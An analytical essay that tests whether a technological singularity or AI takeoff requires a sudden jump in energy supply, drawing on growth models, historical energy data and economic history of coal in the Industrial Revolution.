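# Does a technological singularity need a sudden jump in available energy?

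## The two claims and how to test them

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology advances so fast that human life changes beyond prediction. The best-known version comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than any person at intellectual work could design even better machines, and so start an "intelligence explosion". Writers call the transition from roughly today's pace of technological change to a far faster one "takeoff".

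Computers, factories and laboratories all run on energy, and some writers have concluded that energy decides whether a takeoff can happen at all. Their reasoning comes to two claims and a conclusion:

1. The energy-jump claim: a takeoff needs a large, sudden increase in available energy, meaning energy that people can turn into useful work with the technology of the time.
2. The smooth-gradient claim: energy supply grows only along a smooth gradient, in which each source or level of supply lies within reach of the one before.
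3. So there will be no sudden takeoff.

This section reconstructs the two claims from interviews, essays and papers, because no single book has the whole argument as its thesis. Reuters reported a popular form of the energy-jump claim in *OpenAI CEO Altman says at Davos future AI depends on energy breakthrough* (2024). "There's no way to get there without a breakthrough," said Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had nuclear fusion or cheaper solar power and storage in mind. Stiefel and Coggan go further in *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*. They argue that the energy use of present-day chips will prevent superintelligence, because such a system would have to outdo a large population of humans on hardware orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain. *AI is going to run out of power* (Horton, 2026) is a current example of the smooth-gradient claim. Horton, a former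 British energy official, points to waits of five years or more for large gas turbines and high-voltage transformers, and warns that American AI could slow down without anyone choosing to slow it.

The word "singularity" has to be defined before either claim can be tested. In mathematics it is a point at which a quantity becomes infinite. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, uses it in a similar sense, to mean an infinite change in something observable within a finite time. The usual model is the equation dA/dt = kAʳ, where A is some measure of AI capability, k is a constant and r sets the strength of the feedback. With r = 1, growth is exponential, and each doubling takes as long as the last. With r above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and A becomes infinite in a finite time. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field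 expects this. Modellers expect the equation to fit only for a while.

A finite power supply cannot do an infinite amount of work, so only the looser, non-infinite sense of a singularity is worth testing. According to *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad takes the hypothesis to predict a "discontinuity in human history", after which humanity's fate depends largely on artificial agents. Such a break in how people live need not appear as a break in any graph. Sandberg's *Energy requirements of the singularity* lists nine meanings of "singularity", and their energy needs differ widely.

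The two claims are independent. Altman thinks advanced AI needs an energy breakthrough, and he hopes to get one. If he is right about the need and the breakthrough comes, the energy-jump claim is true, the smooth-gradient claim is false, and a takeoff can go ahead. It is just as coherent for the energy-jump claim to be false and the smooth-gradient claim true. Ord describes models in which AI labour equals computing power multiplied by the efficiency with which AI uses it. AI systems doing research improve that efficiency, which increases the supply of AI researchers while computing power stays fixed. If this feedback were strong enough, a takeoff could happen while energy supply grew as gradually as the smooth-gradient claim predicts.

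Evidence for one claim therefore doesn't support the other. Even a long record of slow energy transitions is not evidence that a takeoff needs a fast one.

### Three readings of "smooth gradient"

Much of the appeal of the smooth-gradient claim comes from an ambiguity in the phrase. At least three different ideas go under it.

On the physical reading, a gradient is a difference between two places, in temperature for instance, and a machine or an organism can do work only while such a difference lasts. Physicists call the part of the energy that can do work free energy. LePoire, in *A Potential Simple Analogous Heat Flow System*, applies the idea to Big History, a field that treats the cosmos, life and civilisation as a single story. One of his illustrations is a pot of oil on a gentle heat. At first the heat simply seeps upward through the oil. As the bottom gets hotter the oil passes a critical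 temperature, begins to circulate in organised cells, and carries heat to the surface far more efficiently. All this is sound physics, but it puts no speed limit on a civilisation. If anything the pot tells against the energy-jump claim, because a smooth increase in heating produces an abrupt change in behaviour. (It is only an analogy, and nobody should put much weight on it.)

The sequence reading concerns the order of energy sources. Each source supplies the tools, materials and wealth with which people reach the next, so a missing source could leave a society stuck. In *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity*, LePoire imagines an Earth on which coal and oil never formed, and concludes that the move from wood, wind and water to advanced renewable technology would have been harder. Even if he is right, we can't tell from the order of the sources how fast a society can move from one to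 the next.

On the pace reading, the number of watts available to people grows gradually. *Profiling 'Threshold 9'* quotes the energy historian Vaclav Smil, who describes energy transitions as "inherently protracted", usually taking decades.

Only the pace reading, on which each step must take a long time, supports the conclusion. The energy-jump claim is about a sudden rise in supply, so the other half of the argument has to rule out such a rise. Neither thermodynamics nor the sequence of energy sources does that by itself. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) cites Damon Binder's design for a minimal solar power system that robots could build, and his finding that it could double on a scale of weeks. If it doubled every four weeks, supply would grow about a thousandfold in forty weeks. Earlier panels would supply the energy to make every new panel, so growth would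 skip no stage in the sequence and the curve would contain no step. Anyone who argues from the sequence of sources to a slow future therefore also needs evidence that each stage must take a long time.

### Power, and what counts as a jump

Energy is an amount, measured in joules. Power is energy per unit of time, measured in watts, or joules per second. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, or about 175 kilowatt-hours a year. The speed of a takeoff depends on power rather than the total amount of energy. A newly discovered uranium deposit adds to the energy within reach, but it adds no power until reactors turn it into heat and electricity at some rate.

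It also matters whether the jump is in the energy supplied to computing or in the world's total supply, because the first can happen without the second. Sandberg, writing before the AI boom of the 2020s, estimated that general-purpose computing used about one petawatt-hour of electricity a year, while the world produced more than 22. On those figures, computing could have had ten times as much electricity with no growth in world supply if other users had given up nearly half of theirs.

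The research project AI Impacts has a usable measure of how big a jump is, which is the number of years of progress at the earlier rate that arrive at once. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) gives the example of a quantity that stands at 600 units and has been gaining two units a year. Five years later an invention takes it to 800. The 200-unit gain equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, and five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of more than 100 years large.

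The same calculation works for energy. Sandberg fitted an exponential curve to world energy use and found a doubling time of 44.8 years. Against that trend, a rise of about 19 percent in one year would be a ten-year discontinuity, and an almost fivefold rise in one year would be a large one.

Fast growth differs from a sudden jump. If world energy use began to grow by 26 percent a year, enough for a tenfold rise in a decade, measurements taken only at the start and end of that decade would show a discontinuity of about 139 years. Monthly measurements would each show a discontinuity of a little over one year, well below the threshold. A true jump comes out at about the same size however often it is measured, so telling the two apart requires frequent data. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history* notes that an apparent jump is often just the start of a new growth rate. For AI itself,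 *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* follows the researcher Paul Christiano in calling a single accelerating curve continuous, however steep it gets, and calling only a switch to a new mode of growth discontinuous.

The measure has two weak points. First, it depends on the earlier trend chosen for comparison. The steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of its time if one assumes that warships, the nearest long record, had been growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if one fits a hyperbola. Second, it depends on the quantity chosen. Nuclear weapons brought some 7,000 years of progress in energy released per weight of explosive, yet AI Impacts found no clear progress in the cost-effectiveness of explosives. Any quantity that starts from zero also makes an infinite jump when it first increases, as AI Impacts notes in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the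 development of AGI*. The first fusion power station would be an infinite jump in fusion electricity but would add very little to the world's power supply. For the argument about takeoff, the relevant quantity is total usable power.

AI Impacts examined 38 technological trends and found large, clear discontinuities in about a third of them. It had picked trends that looked likely to contain some, so a third is closer to an upper bound than an estimate of the overall rate. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* suggests why jumps are not more common: most technologies combine many small inventions, and a version that lacks a few of them usually still works, only less well. Exceptions arise where few people are trying or where physics sets a threshold, as with a nuclear chain reaction. Many people work on energy supply, so a physical threshold is the likelier source of a jump there. Even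 a new source that crosses one must be large relative to existing supply to cause a jump in total available energy.

### Where extra output can come from

For computing, the relation between energy and output takes one line:

useful computation per second = power × operations per joule × useful results per operation

The units cancel to leave results per second. Operations per joule is hardware efficiency, and on ordinary computers it has a physical ceiling set by the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. Results per operation is algorithmic efficiency, which better software improves. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* uses a similar division into chip production, chip technology and software. Because the three factors multiply, their continuously compounded growth rates (the logarithms of the growth factors) add.

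A hypothetical data centre draws 100 megawatts. Its chips perform 10¹² operations per joule, so it performs 10²⁰ operations per second. If one useful result takes 10¹⁵ operations, the output is 100,000 results per second. Over the next year, the owners replace the chips with ones that perform twice as many operations per joule, and rewrite the software so that each result takes a fifth as many operations. Output rises tenfold, to a million results per second, while the power draw stays at 100 megawatts. The natural logarithm of the increase is 2.30, the sum of 0 from power, 0.69 from hardware and 1.61 from software.

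A second data centre has the same starting point, but its owners build nine more halls with the old chips and software, and draw 1,000 megawatts. Output is again a million results per second, and this time all 2.30 comes from power.

Hutter draws a similar contrast on a larger scale. In his "inward" explosion, a fixed amount of matter becomes ever more efficient computers, and in his "outward" explosion, a growing amount of matter becomes computers of fixed efficiency. In 2012 he thought real progress was a mixture of the two. In the figures Sandberg used, growth was nearly all inward. Computing capacity was growing by 58 percent a year and operations per joule were doubling every 1.57 years, so power was growing by between one and two percent a year.

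The identity is true by definition, so it can divide up an increase but can't show what caused it. The first data centre needed a factory to make the new chips, and perhaps a great deal of computing to find the better software, and both used energy elsewhere. The identity also covers only computation. Smelting aluminium and moving freight have their own ratios of output to energy, which may not improve as fast.

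### Three questions for each case

Three questions bring the two claims into contact with evidence, whether the case is a historical one or a proposal.

- Did supply jump? The answer should be in usable watts, against the earlier trend, and for the world or industry that the case concerns.
- Did the jump come before the acceleration? Growing industries buy more energy, so a rise in supply that comes afterwards may be a result of the acceleration.
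- Could the acceleration have happened without the jump?

The question about necessity is by far the hardest to answer, because nobody can rerun history. Where the output is computation, the identity gives a first estimate. If power contributed a tenth of the growth, measured in logarithms, most of the growth had other immediate sources. For other outputs, we have to reason about alternative histories, which LePoire himself regards as insightful but not definitive. People can easily mistake the most visible input for the cause. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Tamay Besiroglu compared the phrase "intelligence explosion" to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Physical power did increase drastically in those years, but so did many other things.

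A single acceleration without an earlier energy jump would show that the energy-jump claim is not a general law, though its defenders could still argue that the next takeoff will be different. Likewise, a single large jump in total supply would show that the smooth-gradient claim, read as a claim about pace, is not a general law. If an acceleration follows a jump, this supports the energy-jump claim only to the extent that the acceleration could not have happened without the jump.

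A jump may also occur without leading to a takeoff. The energy-jump claim would survive, since something can be necessary without being sufficient, a point LePoire makes about energy flow and complexity. But it would be strong evidence against expecting a takeoff simply because a new source of energy has arrived. Record building heights show a similar pattern. The Egyptian pyramids were more than a thousand years ahead of the earlier trend, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

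## Theories that measure progress by energy

Since about 1900, several writers have measured progress by energy. The best-known measure, the Kardashev scale, ranks civilisations by the total power they command. Others count coal, watts per kilogram or calories per person. If progress is defined as energy use, a singularity needs a jump in energy by definition, because any leap in progress is a leap in energy. The definition can't settle whether human life could change beyond prediction while the energy supply stayed level. That depends on whether energy drives the changes people care about, which requires evidence.

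### Coal and the law of acceleration

The American historian Henry Adams, in *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), proposed measuring the progress of society by its coal. By his rough estimate, the power the world got from coal doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. He compared this with the growth in the power of ocean steamers. In 1905 a passenger could cross the ocean on a steamer of 30,000 horsepower. Halving that for each earlier decade gives 234 horsepower for 1835, which Adams considered accurate enough.

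Outside those decades, he guessed the doubling time. He assumed 25 or 50 years for the eighteenth century, applied the same rate back to 1400, and left statisticians to correct it. He expected every American alive in 2000 to "know how to control unlimited power". A century of ten-year doublings would have multiplied power about a thousandfold. Actual growth was far slower. Sandberg's curve for world energy use doubles every 44.8 years, although it measures energy consumed, and useful work grew somewhat faster.

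A constant ten-year doubling is steady exponential growth, so the acceleration in Adams's law comes from the slower rates he assumed for earlier centuries. The quantity he had doubling each decade was "utilized power", not coal output, and by his own account each ton of coal gave three to four times as much power by the end of the period. Six doublings make a 64-fold rise in power, but only a 16- to 21-fold rise without the gain in efficiency, so tonnage doubled every 14 or 15 years. Measured in logarithms, the gain in efficiency supplied between a quarter and a third of the growth in power.

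Five years later, in *The Rule of Phase Applied to History* (1909), Adams tried a law that did not involve coal. He suggested that history passes through phases, each lasting the square root of the number of years in the one before. The "mechanical" phase had lasted 300 years, from 1600 to 1900. An electric phase would last about seventeen years and an "ethereal" phase about four, which would bring human thought to the limit of its possibilities in 1921. If the mechanical phase lasted until 2000 instead, the date would be about 2025.

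The predicted date depends on the unit of time, so the rule can't be a law of nature. With time measured in centuries rather than years, the mechanical phase lasted 3 and the electric phase would last √3, or 1.73, so it would end in 2073 instead of 1917.

### Watts per kilogram

In *A Singular Universe of Many Singularities*, the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson (2012) measures a system's complexity by its energy rate density, the free energy that flows through it each second per unit of mass. He has a great deal of data on this measure. He argues against using total energy because a star has far more of it than an amoeba but is simpler. His values, converted to watts per kilogram, are below.

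| System | Watts per kilogram |
|---|---|
| The Milky Way | 0.00001 |
| The Sun | 0.0002 |
| The most recently evolved plants | 1 |
| Human body | 2 |
| Human brain | 15 |
| Hunter-gatherer societies | 3 |
| Early farming societies | 10 |
| Humanity as a whole, about 2010 | 50 |
| The most developed countries | 200 |
| Laptop computer | 28 |
| Latest fighter jets | 8,200 |

Systems that appeared later in cosmic history tend to have higher values, and the rise has accelerated. Chaisson finds that the values for societies and machines combined grow faster than exponentially, and he concludes that a technological singularity is near. But he uses "singularity" to mean a major evolutionary milestone, and he counts many, including the first stars, the origin of life, multicellular organisms and language. He thinks the coming one is no more significant than the others, and says he cannot tell from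 his data whether machines will displace people or live alongside them.

Chaisson's work supports the idea that complexity depends on energy, but it offers little support for the need for a sudden jump. He finds that energy rate density often grows quickly in a given type of system and then levels off, and he argues that either too much or too little energy will destroy a system. Theodore Modis, a specialist in such S-shaped growth curves, replied in a comment printed with the chapter that the curves for societies and machines were already flattening and that he expected a slowdown.

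Modis also doubted that the measure captures complexity. He wrote that nobody will accept that a jet engine is a thousand times more complex than a mammal. On Chaisson's figures, cycling scores four times as high as playing the violin, and a laptop scores almost twice as high as a human brain. Chaisson accepts that the laptop is more complex than the brain, though not more intelligent. This makes it awkward to use the measure to forecast an intelligence explosion.

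The values for societies also depend on which mass is counted. Chaisson divides humanity's 18 terawatts by the mass of human bodies and leaves out buildings, roads and machines, although much of the energy flows through them. If he included them, the figure of 50 watts per kilogram would be far lower.

### Energy per person since the Ice Age

The historian and archaeologist Ian Morris has assembled the longest record of energy use per person. In *Social Development* (Morris, 2010), he scored Eastern and Western societies since 14,000 BCE on four traits: energy capture, organisation, war-making capacity and information technology. In *Prosperity in the Very Long Run* (Morris, 2022), he calls energy rate density "the essence of prosperity".

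The geoscientist Earl Cook published an older set of estimates in 1971. They rise from 2,000 kilocalories a day for *Homo habilis*, an early human relative, to 230,000 for a North American of the time, or from about 100 watts to 11 kilowatts. Cook gave no sources, but Morris gathered his own data for the past sixteen thousand years and got similar numbers. Morris estimates that energy capture per person doubled roughly every 2,500 years before 1800 and every 75 years since.

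Morris's account of the period just before 1800 is the best historical evidence in this literature for the claim that a singularity needs a sudden jump in energy. Rome in about 100 CE, Song China in about 1100 and the great Eurasian states of about 1700 all reached what Morris regards as a hard ceiling on farming economies. In Chaisson's units, the Roman peak was about 30 watts per kilogram. Migration, epidemics, state failure, broken trade routes and climate change brought the earlier societies back down, and Europeans got past the ceiling only with fossil fuels.

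The same record shows that technology can advance without a rise in energy per person. Energy capture was about as high in 1492 as in the first centuries CE, after a long slump and recovery. Over that period western Europe gained gunpowder, the compass, clocks, spectacles, paper, Arabic numerals and the printing press, most of which Adams himself listed as signs of progress. These advances did not amount to a takeoff, but measuring progress by energy would miss them, because it would show no net progress over the period.

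Extending Morris's modern trend to 2100 produces no jump either. If energy use per person doubled every 75 years, it would grow by less than one percent a year and multiply by about 2.5 over the century, so a person who uses 11 kilowatts would use 28. Even this may be too high, since world energy use per person has been roughly flat since the 1970s. If Morris's development index rose much faster than this projected rate, most of the increase would have to come from other traits, such as information technology. His energy scores leave out gains in efficiency. He suspects that including them would strengthen the upward pattern, but he found no straightforward way to do it.

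### Does energy come first?

Energy use and complexity have risen together for a very long time. This could be because energy drove complexity, because more complex societies found more energy, or both. Chaisson claims only that rising energy use was "quite possibly driving" cultural advance.

He gives one good example of energy acting as a cause. Cooking let early humans get more calories out of the same food, and the surplus could support bigger brains and free time for social life and the division of labour, though cooking was itself an invention. In an example from Morris, the change began with the climate. People in the Middle East had cultivated wild cereals for some ten thousand years without domesticating them. Then the Ice Age ended, the climate became warm and stable, and domesticated strains, which regularly yield twice as many calories for the same labour, gradually took over.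 Here more energy came first and no one needed a new idea, but the change took more than three thousand years.

Elsewhere in Morris's history, knowledge comes before gains in energy. In about 6300 BCE farmers worked out how to harness cattle to ploughs, and a family could then farm two or three times as much land. The nearest thing to an experiment is what happened to the Polar Inuit of northern Greenland. In the 1820s an epidemic killed most of their elders, and no survivor knew how to build a kayak. They could no longer fish, their numbers fell, and more skills disappeared with the people who had them. By the 1850s they could hunt seals for only part of the year and could not catch caribou at all. Their energy supply had shrunk because they had lost knowledge. They recovered without a new source of energy after a group from Baffin Island taught them the lost techniques in 1862.

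Morris describes higher energy rate densities as a side effect of accumulating culture. The relationship is probably a loop, in which knowledge gives people access to more energy, and energy supports more people who can add to knowledge. A shortage of energy can therefore hold progress back, but that doesn't mean the next acceleration has to begin with energy.

### Why watts per kilogram do not fix a total

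Even if Chaisson's curve is right and a singularity would need an extreme energy rate density, that density would not determine how much power it needed, as his own list of computers shows. ENIAC, a room-sized machine of the 1940s, drew 50 kilowatts and had a density of 6.4 watts per kilogram. His laptop drew 60 watts and had a density of 28. The density rose more than fourfold while the power fell more than 800-fold. The laptop also roughly matched the early supercomputers, although a single cabinet of the Cray-1, a supercomputer of the 1970s, drew about 22 kilowatts at a slightly higher density.

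*Energy requirements of the singularity* puts this in general terms. Energy rate density Φ is power divided by mass, so a system can stay on an exponential curve by drawing more power or by getting lighter. Waste heat even pushes it towards the second. A sphere produces heat throughout its volume but loses it only through its surface. If it cools by radiating into space, its largest possible radius is

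R = 3σT⁴ / (ρΦ)

where T is the highest temperature it can stand, ρ is its mass per unit of volume and σ is the physical constant that relates temperature to radiated heat.

A sphere as dense as water that can run at 77 °C can have a radius of up to 17 centimetres if it uses 15 watts per kilogram, as the human brain does. At that size it draws about 310 watts. At ten times that power density, 150 watts per kilogram, the maximum radius is 1.7 centimetres and the sphere draws 3.1 watts, a hundredth as much. Pumping the heat out through pipes would allow larger spheres, but the maximum radius would still be inversely proportional to the power density.

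This limits each object but not how many there can be. Sandberg imagines small, intense "detonations" that use up local resources and perhaps spread. Each would need very little power, but a billion of them would need a great deal.

### Which singularities need energy

Sandberg's nine meanings of "singularity" show how much of the energy-jump claim depends on the meaning a writer has in mind.

| Meaning | Energy demand, according to Sandberg |
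|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Seems to rise, but could fall if efficiency grows faster |
| Self-improving technology | Unclear |
| Intelligence explosion | Unclear |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Unclear |
| Prediction horizon (a point past which nobody can forecast) | None implied |
| Phase transition (a change in how society is organised) | Possibly a fixed amount, possibly none in particular |
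| Complexity disaster (growth that runs into ever more frequent crises) | Rises rapidly |
| Inflexion point (the moment when growth starts to slow) | May coincide with peak energy use, but need not |
| Infinite progress | Not normally possible in the physical universe |

A rapidly rising demand for resources is a typical prediction only of the complexity disaster, where that demand causes the crises. For the three meanings closest to current debates about AI, the answer depends on how superintelligence can be achieved, which nobody knew when Sandberg wrote. Its energy needs are modest if it takes mainly clever insights, but could be very large if it takes a vast computational search.

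The most interesting support for the energy-jump claim comes from comparing a singularity to a phase transition. In a first-order transition, such as melting ice, the material must absorb a fixed amount of energy. Each kilogram of ice at 0 °C needs about 334 kilojoules to melt, and its temperature stays constant as it does. Sandberg suggests that a society might likewise need a fixed, possibly large, amount of energy to reorganise itself. A second-order transition, such as iron becoming magnetic as it cools past a critical temperature, needs no such input. Near that temperature, the iron responds more and more strongly to small influences, until local fluctuations grow into a new overall order. Sandberg sees no particular energy requirement for a singularity of this kind.

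Even the first-order case does not show that a singularity needs a sudden rise in energy supply, because the transition requires an amount of energy rather than a jump in power. A heater that delivers 100 watts to a kilogram of ice melts it in just under an hour, and a 1,000-watt heater does it in under six minutes. More power makes the change faster, but it is necessary only if heat leaks away as fast as the weaker heater supplies it. Similarly, a civilisation that used its whole energy supply on upkeep would have nothing left for building anything new. It would need more power, or a way to maintain itself with less.

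### A simulated electricity shortage

Lahoz-Beltra (2014), in *The 'crisis of noosphere' as a limiting factor*, uses a simulation to argue that a shortage of energy will prevent a singularity. "Noosphere" is an old term for the sphere of human thought, which he equates with the internet. His model assumes that stored data grows exponentially from 1,000 exabytes (10²¹ bytes) in 2013. He estimates that the internet used two percent of the world's electricity that year, about the output of 30 nuclear power stations. He concludes that the internet will need 66 percent of the world's electricity by 2045 and all of it by 2062 or 2063, when the internet will collapse.

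The result depends on the assumptions that world electricity production never grows and that computers never become more efficient. Anything that grows exponentially and uses a fixed amount of energy per unit will eventually exhaust a fixed supply, so only the timing is uncertain.

The dates in Lahoz-Beltra's paper don't answer the question. The program for this scenario calculates exabytes of data and doesn't include electricity. In the paper's figures, the internet's share of the world's electricity starts at two percent in 2013 and rises by two percentage points a year, although the data grow exponentially. At fixed efficiency, the internet would use all the world's electricity once its data had grown fiftyfold. The paper gives the doubling time of the data as one year in one place and two years in another, and the growth constant in the program implies about four months. Those rates put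 the collapse in about 2019, 2024 and 2015 respectively, and it did not happen.

His forecast for 2045 contradicts the assumption of fixed efficiency. He predicts that the internet will by then hold about 4.3 × 10¹² exabytes, some four billion times as much as in 2013, while using only 33 times as much electricity. That would require the data stored per watt to increase about 130-million-fold.

Efficiency gains can reverse the growth in power needs. If data doubles every two years while the energy needed per unit of data halves every 1.57 years, as it did for computation by Sandberg's figures, the internet's power needs would fall by about nine percent a year. Storage may not improve as fast as computation, and neither trend can continue forever, but a forecast that ignores efficiency can't predict when electricity will run short.

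Lahoz-Beltra does not think the limit is permanent. His second model, which he calls a metaphor, uses ecologists' predator-prey equations, with the internet as the predator and electricity as the prey. Both rise and fall in cycles, and neither disappears. To get past the shortage, he proposes an internet that can grow and shrink with the available power and runs on a speculative new kind of computer that uses DNA for memory. This internet would reach the singularity by using far less electricity.

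## Coal and the Industrial Revolution

Ian Morris argues that farming societies from Rome to Song China ran into a ceiling that Europeans passed only with fossil fuels. Britain passed it first, during the Industrial Revolution, which is the precedent people cite most often for an energy jump. It seems to fit, because within a few generations Britain switched from muscle, wood and water to coal and steam, and incomes that had barely moved for centuries were rising.

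### A long climb

The historian E. A. Wrigley's *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution* (2010) compares coal with every other source of energy in England and Wales, including fodder for horses and food for people. The growth rates in this table are calculated from his figures.

| Date | English coal output, million tons | Growth per year since the row above | All energy used in England and Wales, petajoules a year | Growth per year since the row above | Coal's share of all energy |
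|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1560s | 0.18 | – | 65 | – | 11% |
| 1700–9 | 2.2 | 1.8% | 169 | 0.7% | 50% |
| 1750–9 | 4.3 | 1.3% | 231 | 0.6% | 61% |
| 1800–9 | 11.2 | 1.9% | 517 | 1.6% | 79% |
| 1850–9 | 51.7 | 3.1% | 1,835 | 2.6% | 92% |

English coal output grew almost 300-fold in 290 years, or about 2 percent a year. Growth slowed in the early eighteenth century and passed 3 percent only after 1800. By 1700, about sixty years before the usual date for the start of the Industrial Revolution, coal supplied half of all energy. Brewers, salt boilers, glassmakers and brickmakers had mostly switched to it by then.

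The climb looks even steadier per person. *Changing Living Spaces* reproduces Wrigley's series with extra dates. The average person used 3.2 gigajoules of coal a year in 1600–9, 6.8 in 1650–9, 14.7 in 1700–9, 21.4 in the 1750s, 41.4 in the 1800s and, from the table above, about 89 in the 1850s. Coal use per person therefore roughly doubled every fifty years for two and a half centuries, except between 1700 and 1750, when it grew more slowly. It grew no faster in the first half of the nineteenth century than in the second half of the seventeenth.

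Total energy use accelerated partly because population grew faster after 1750. The rest of the acceleration came from coal's rising share of the total. Coal use grew quickly and other energy use grew slowly, so as coal went from a tenth of the total to nine-tenths, the total's growth rate caught up with coal's. Neither effect required a sudden change in the coalfields.

By AI Impacts' measure, the rise in energy use was not a jump. Total supply went from about 2 gigawatts in the 1560s to 7 in the 1750s and 58 in the 1850s. Growth averaged about two-thirds of a percent a year until the 1750s, and the following century brought as much growth as 310 years at that rate. Comparing only the start and end of that century gives a discontinuity of about 210 years. But the average year brought about three years' worth of progress, an excess of two years, and AI Impacts counts a discontinuity only when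 the excess is at least ten. Averages over fifty years could in principle hide a step, but miners dug coal by hand from many separate pits, so there is little reason to expect one.

### Heat first, motion later

For most of the Industrial Revolution, people burned coal mainly for heat. Wrigley (2016) finds in *Energy consumption* that human and animal muscle remained the main source of mechanical energy until the early decades of the nineteenth century. In 1800, only about a tenth of coal went to steam engines, according to *England's early energy transition to fossil fuels*.

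Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 pumped water out of coal mines. It wasted most of its heat, because each stroke cooled the cylinder and the next had to warm it again. James Watt condensed the steam in a separate vessel, so the cylinder stayed hot. Compound engines used the same steam twice, first in a high-pressure cylinder and then in a low-pressure one. Estimates vary with the engine and its condition, but a Newcomen engine turned roughly 0.5 to 1 percent of the energy in its coal into work, a Watt engine 2 to 4 percent, and a good compound engine of the later nineteenth century 10 percent or more.

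Steam power was still small in 1800. If engines burned a tenth of that decade's coal, they used about 41 petajoules a year. At 3 percent efficiency, they would have delivered about 1.2 petajoules of work. Draught animals ate 34 petajoules of fodder, so they would have matched the engines by turning 3.6 percent of it into work, and a working horse converts a larger share than that.

These figures also allow a rough division of the growth in steam power between coal and engines, assuming that engines burned a constant share of English coal. Coal output rose twelvefold between the 1750s and the 1850s. If efficiency rose from 0.75 to 3 percent over that period, the work done rose 48-fold, and in logarithms 64 percent of the increase came from more coal and 36 percent from better engines. If every engine had been a compound engine with 10 percent efficiency by the end, the increase would have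 been 160-fold, split about equally. The first case is closer to the truth for the 1850s, when good compounds were still rare. It also roughly agrees with Henry Adams's figures for 1840 to 1900, in which efficiency accounted for between a quarter and a third of the growth in power.

Steam engines used a growing share of the coal, which makes coal's contribution larger. But Newcomen's early engines were practical mainly at the pithead, where fuel cost almost nothing. More efficient engines were worth running in more places, so some of the increase in coal use resulted from better engines.

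By 1870, steam provided 90 percent of the horsepower of British industry, according to the Economics Observatory's *What can we learn from the role of coal in the industrial revolution*. That was more than a century after the usual starting date for the Industrial Revolution. If the energy jump was steam power, most of it came after the acceleration had begun.

### Did coal remove a limit?

The case for coal doesn't depend on a sudden jump in energy, however. Wrigley bases it on the limits of land. In what he calls an organic economy, almost everything people eat, wear, build with or burn has to be grown. As population and industry expand, they compete for the same land, which raises costs and eventually stops growth. Even iron depended on land, because smelting it required charcoal made from wood. Wrigley estimated that producing 10,000 tons of iron meant felling 100,000 acres of woodland.

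Coal came from underground, so mining it took up very little land. Replacing the coal that England mined in 1700 with a sustainable supply of wood would have taken two or three million acres, and by 1800 it would have taken 11 million, more than a third of the country. Wrigley estimates London's needs from those of Odense, a Danish town of about 5,000 people that burned some 15,000 cartloads of firewood and 12,000 of peat a year. London in the late seventeenth century was a hundred times larger. Without coal, it might have needed two million cartloads of firewood a year, about 1,250 square miles of woodland to grow them, and more land to feed the horses that pulled the carts.

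Wrigley calls the switch to coal necessary but not sufficient for the Industrial Revolution. The economists David Stern and Astrid Kander reached a similar view in 2012 from two centuries of Swedish data. They added energy to a standard model of economic growth and found that labour and capital were poor substitutes for it. In such an economy, scarce energy limits output however many workers and machines there are. Once energy is plentiful, more of it adds little, and growth depends mainly on other things. They concluded that energy mattered a great deal to Swedish growth before the mid-twentieth century and less afterwards.

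The opposing case comes from economic historians who tried to estimate coal's economic contribution. Clark and Jacks, in *Coal and the Industrial Revolution, 1740-1869*, start from the fact that coal output rose enormously while the price at the pithead stayed roughly level. Either miners got much better at reaching deep coal, or deep coal had never been much harder to get than shallow coal. The price and output data fit both explanations equally well.

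Clark and Jacks use the rents that mine operators paid to landowners to distinguish between the two. If landowners in the 1740s had expected coal to become much more expensive as the shallow seams ran out, the owner of a shallow seam would have done best to wait, and only a high rent would have persuaded him to let anyone dig. In a simulation based on this assumption, rents come to 42 percent of the pithead price. In more than 200 actual leases from north-east England, they averaged about 10 percent, and in the 1740s the simulated rents were about ten times the real ones. A cartel of producers also paid one owner £300 a year for 42 years to keep his colliery closed, which would have been pointless if he had wanted to wait anyway.

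Clark and Jacks conclude that plenty of coal was available at a nearly constant cost, and that coal output grew because demand did. Population and incomes rose, ironmakers learned to use coal, taxes fell and shipping got cheaper. They think the expansion could have happened at any time before 1760. Productivity in coal mining rose by only about 0.1 percent a year, against 3.1 percent in cotton. They estimate that national output in the 1860s would have been 0.2 percent lower if mining had not improved. Without the improvements in textiles, output per person would have been at least 23 percent lower.

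Those last figures measure what *improvements in mining* added, not what the country would have lost without coal. Clark and Jacks estimate that loss in two hypothetical cases. If England's coal had been in Ireland or the Netherlands, the extra shipping would have cost about 3.9 percent of English GDP. If Europe had had no coal at all, people could have heated their homes with wood from the Baltic and Canada, at an extra cost of about 2 percent of GDP in the 1860s. Replacing industrial coal would have added at least another 4 percent, had industry used as much energy as before. The version published in 2007 apparently gives a lower total, since *Coal and the European Industrial Revolution* (Fernihough and O'Rourke, 2014) reports it as no more than 4 percent.

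Joel Mokyr, another economic historian, thinks that without coal, inventors would have put their ingenuity into water power, peat, wood and machines that used less fuel. Fernihough and O'Rourke quote his view that scarcity is "a steering mechanism, not a primum movens". Mokyr also looked at Ireland, where coal cost two to two and a half times as much as in Britain. Outside metalworking, fuel was at most 4 percent of Irish manufacturers' costs, and he argues that lower Irish wages should have more than made up for the higher price of coal.

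Both sides accept that replacing coal with wood would have taken a great deal of land. Clark and Jacks calculate that an acre of English woodland yields the energy of 0.87 tons of coal a year. By the 1860s, replacing household coal alone would have taken 25 million acres, nearly all the farmland in England. That limit is as severe as any Wrigley describes. The two sides disagree about whether trade and substitution could have got around it, and at what price.

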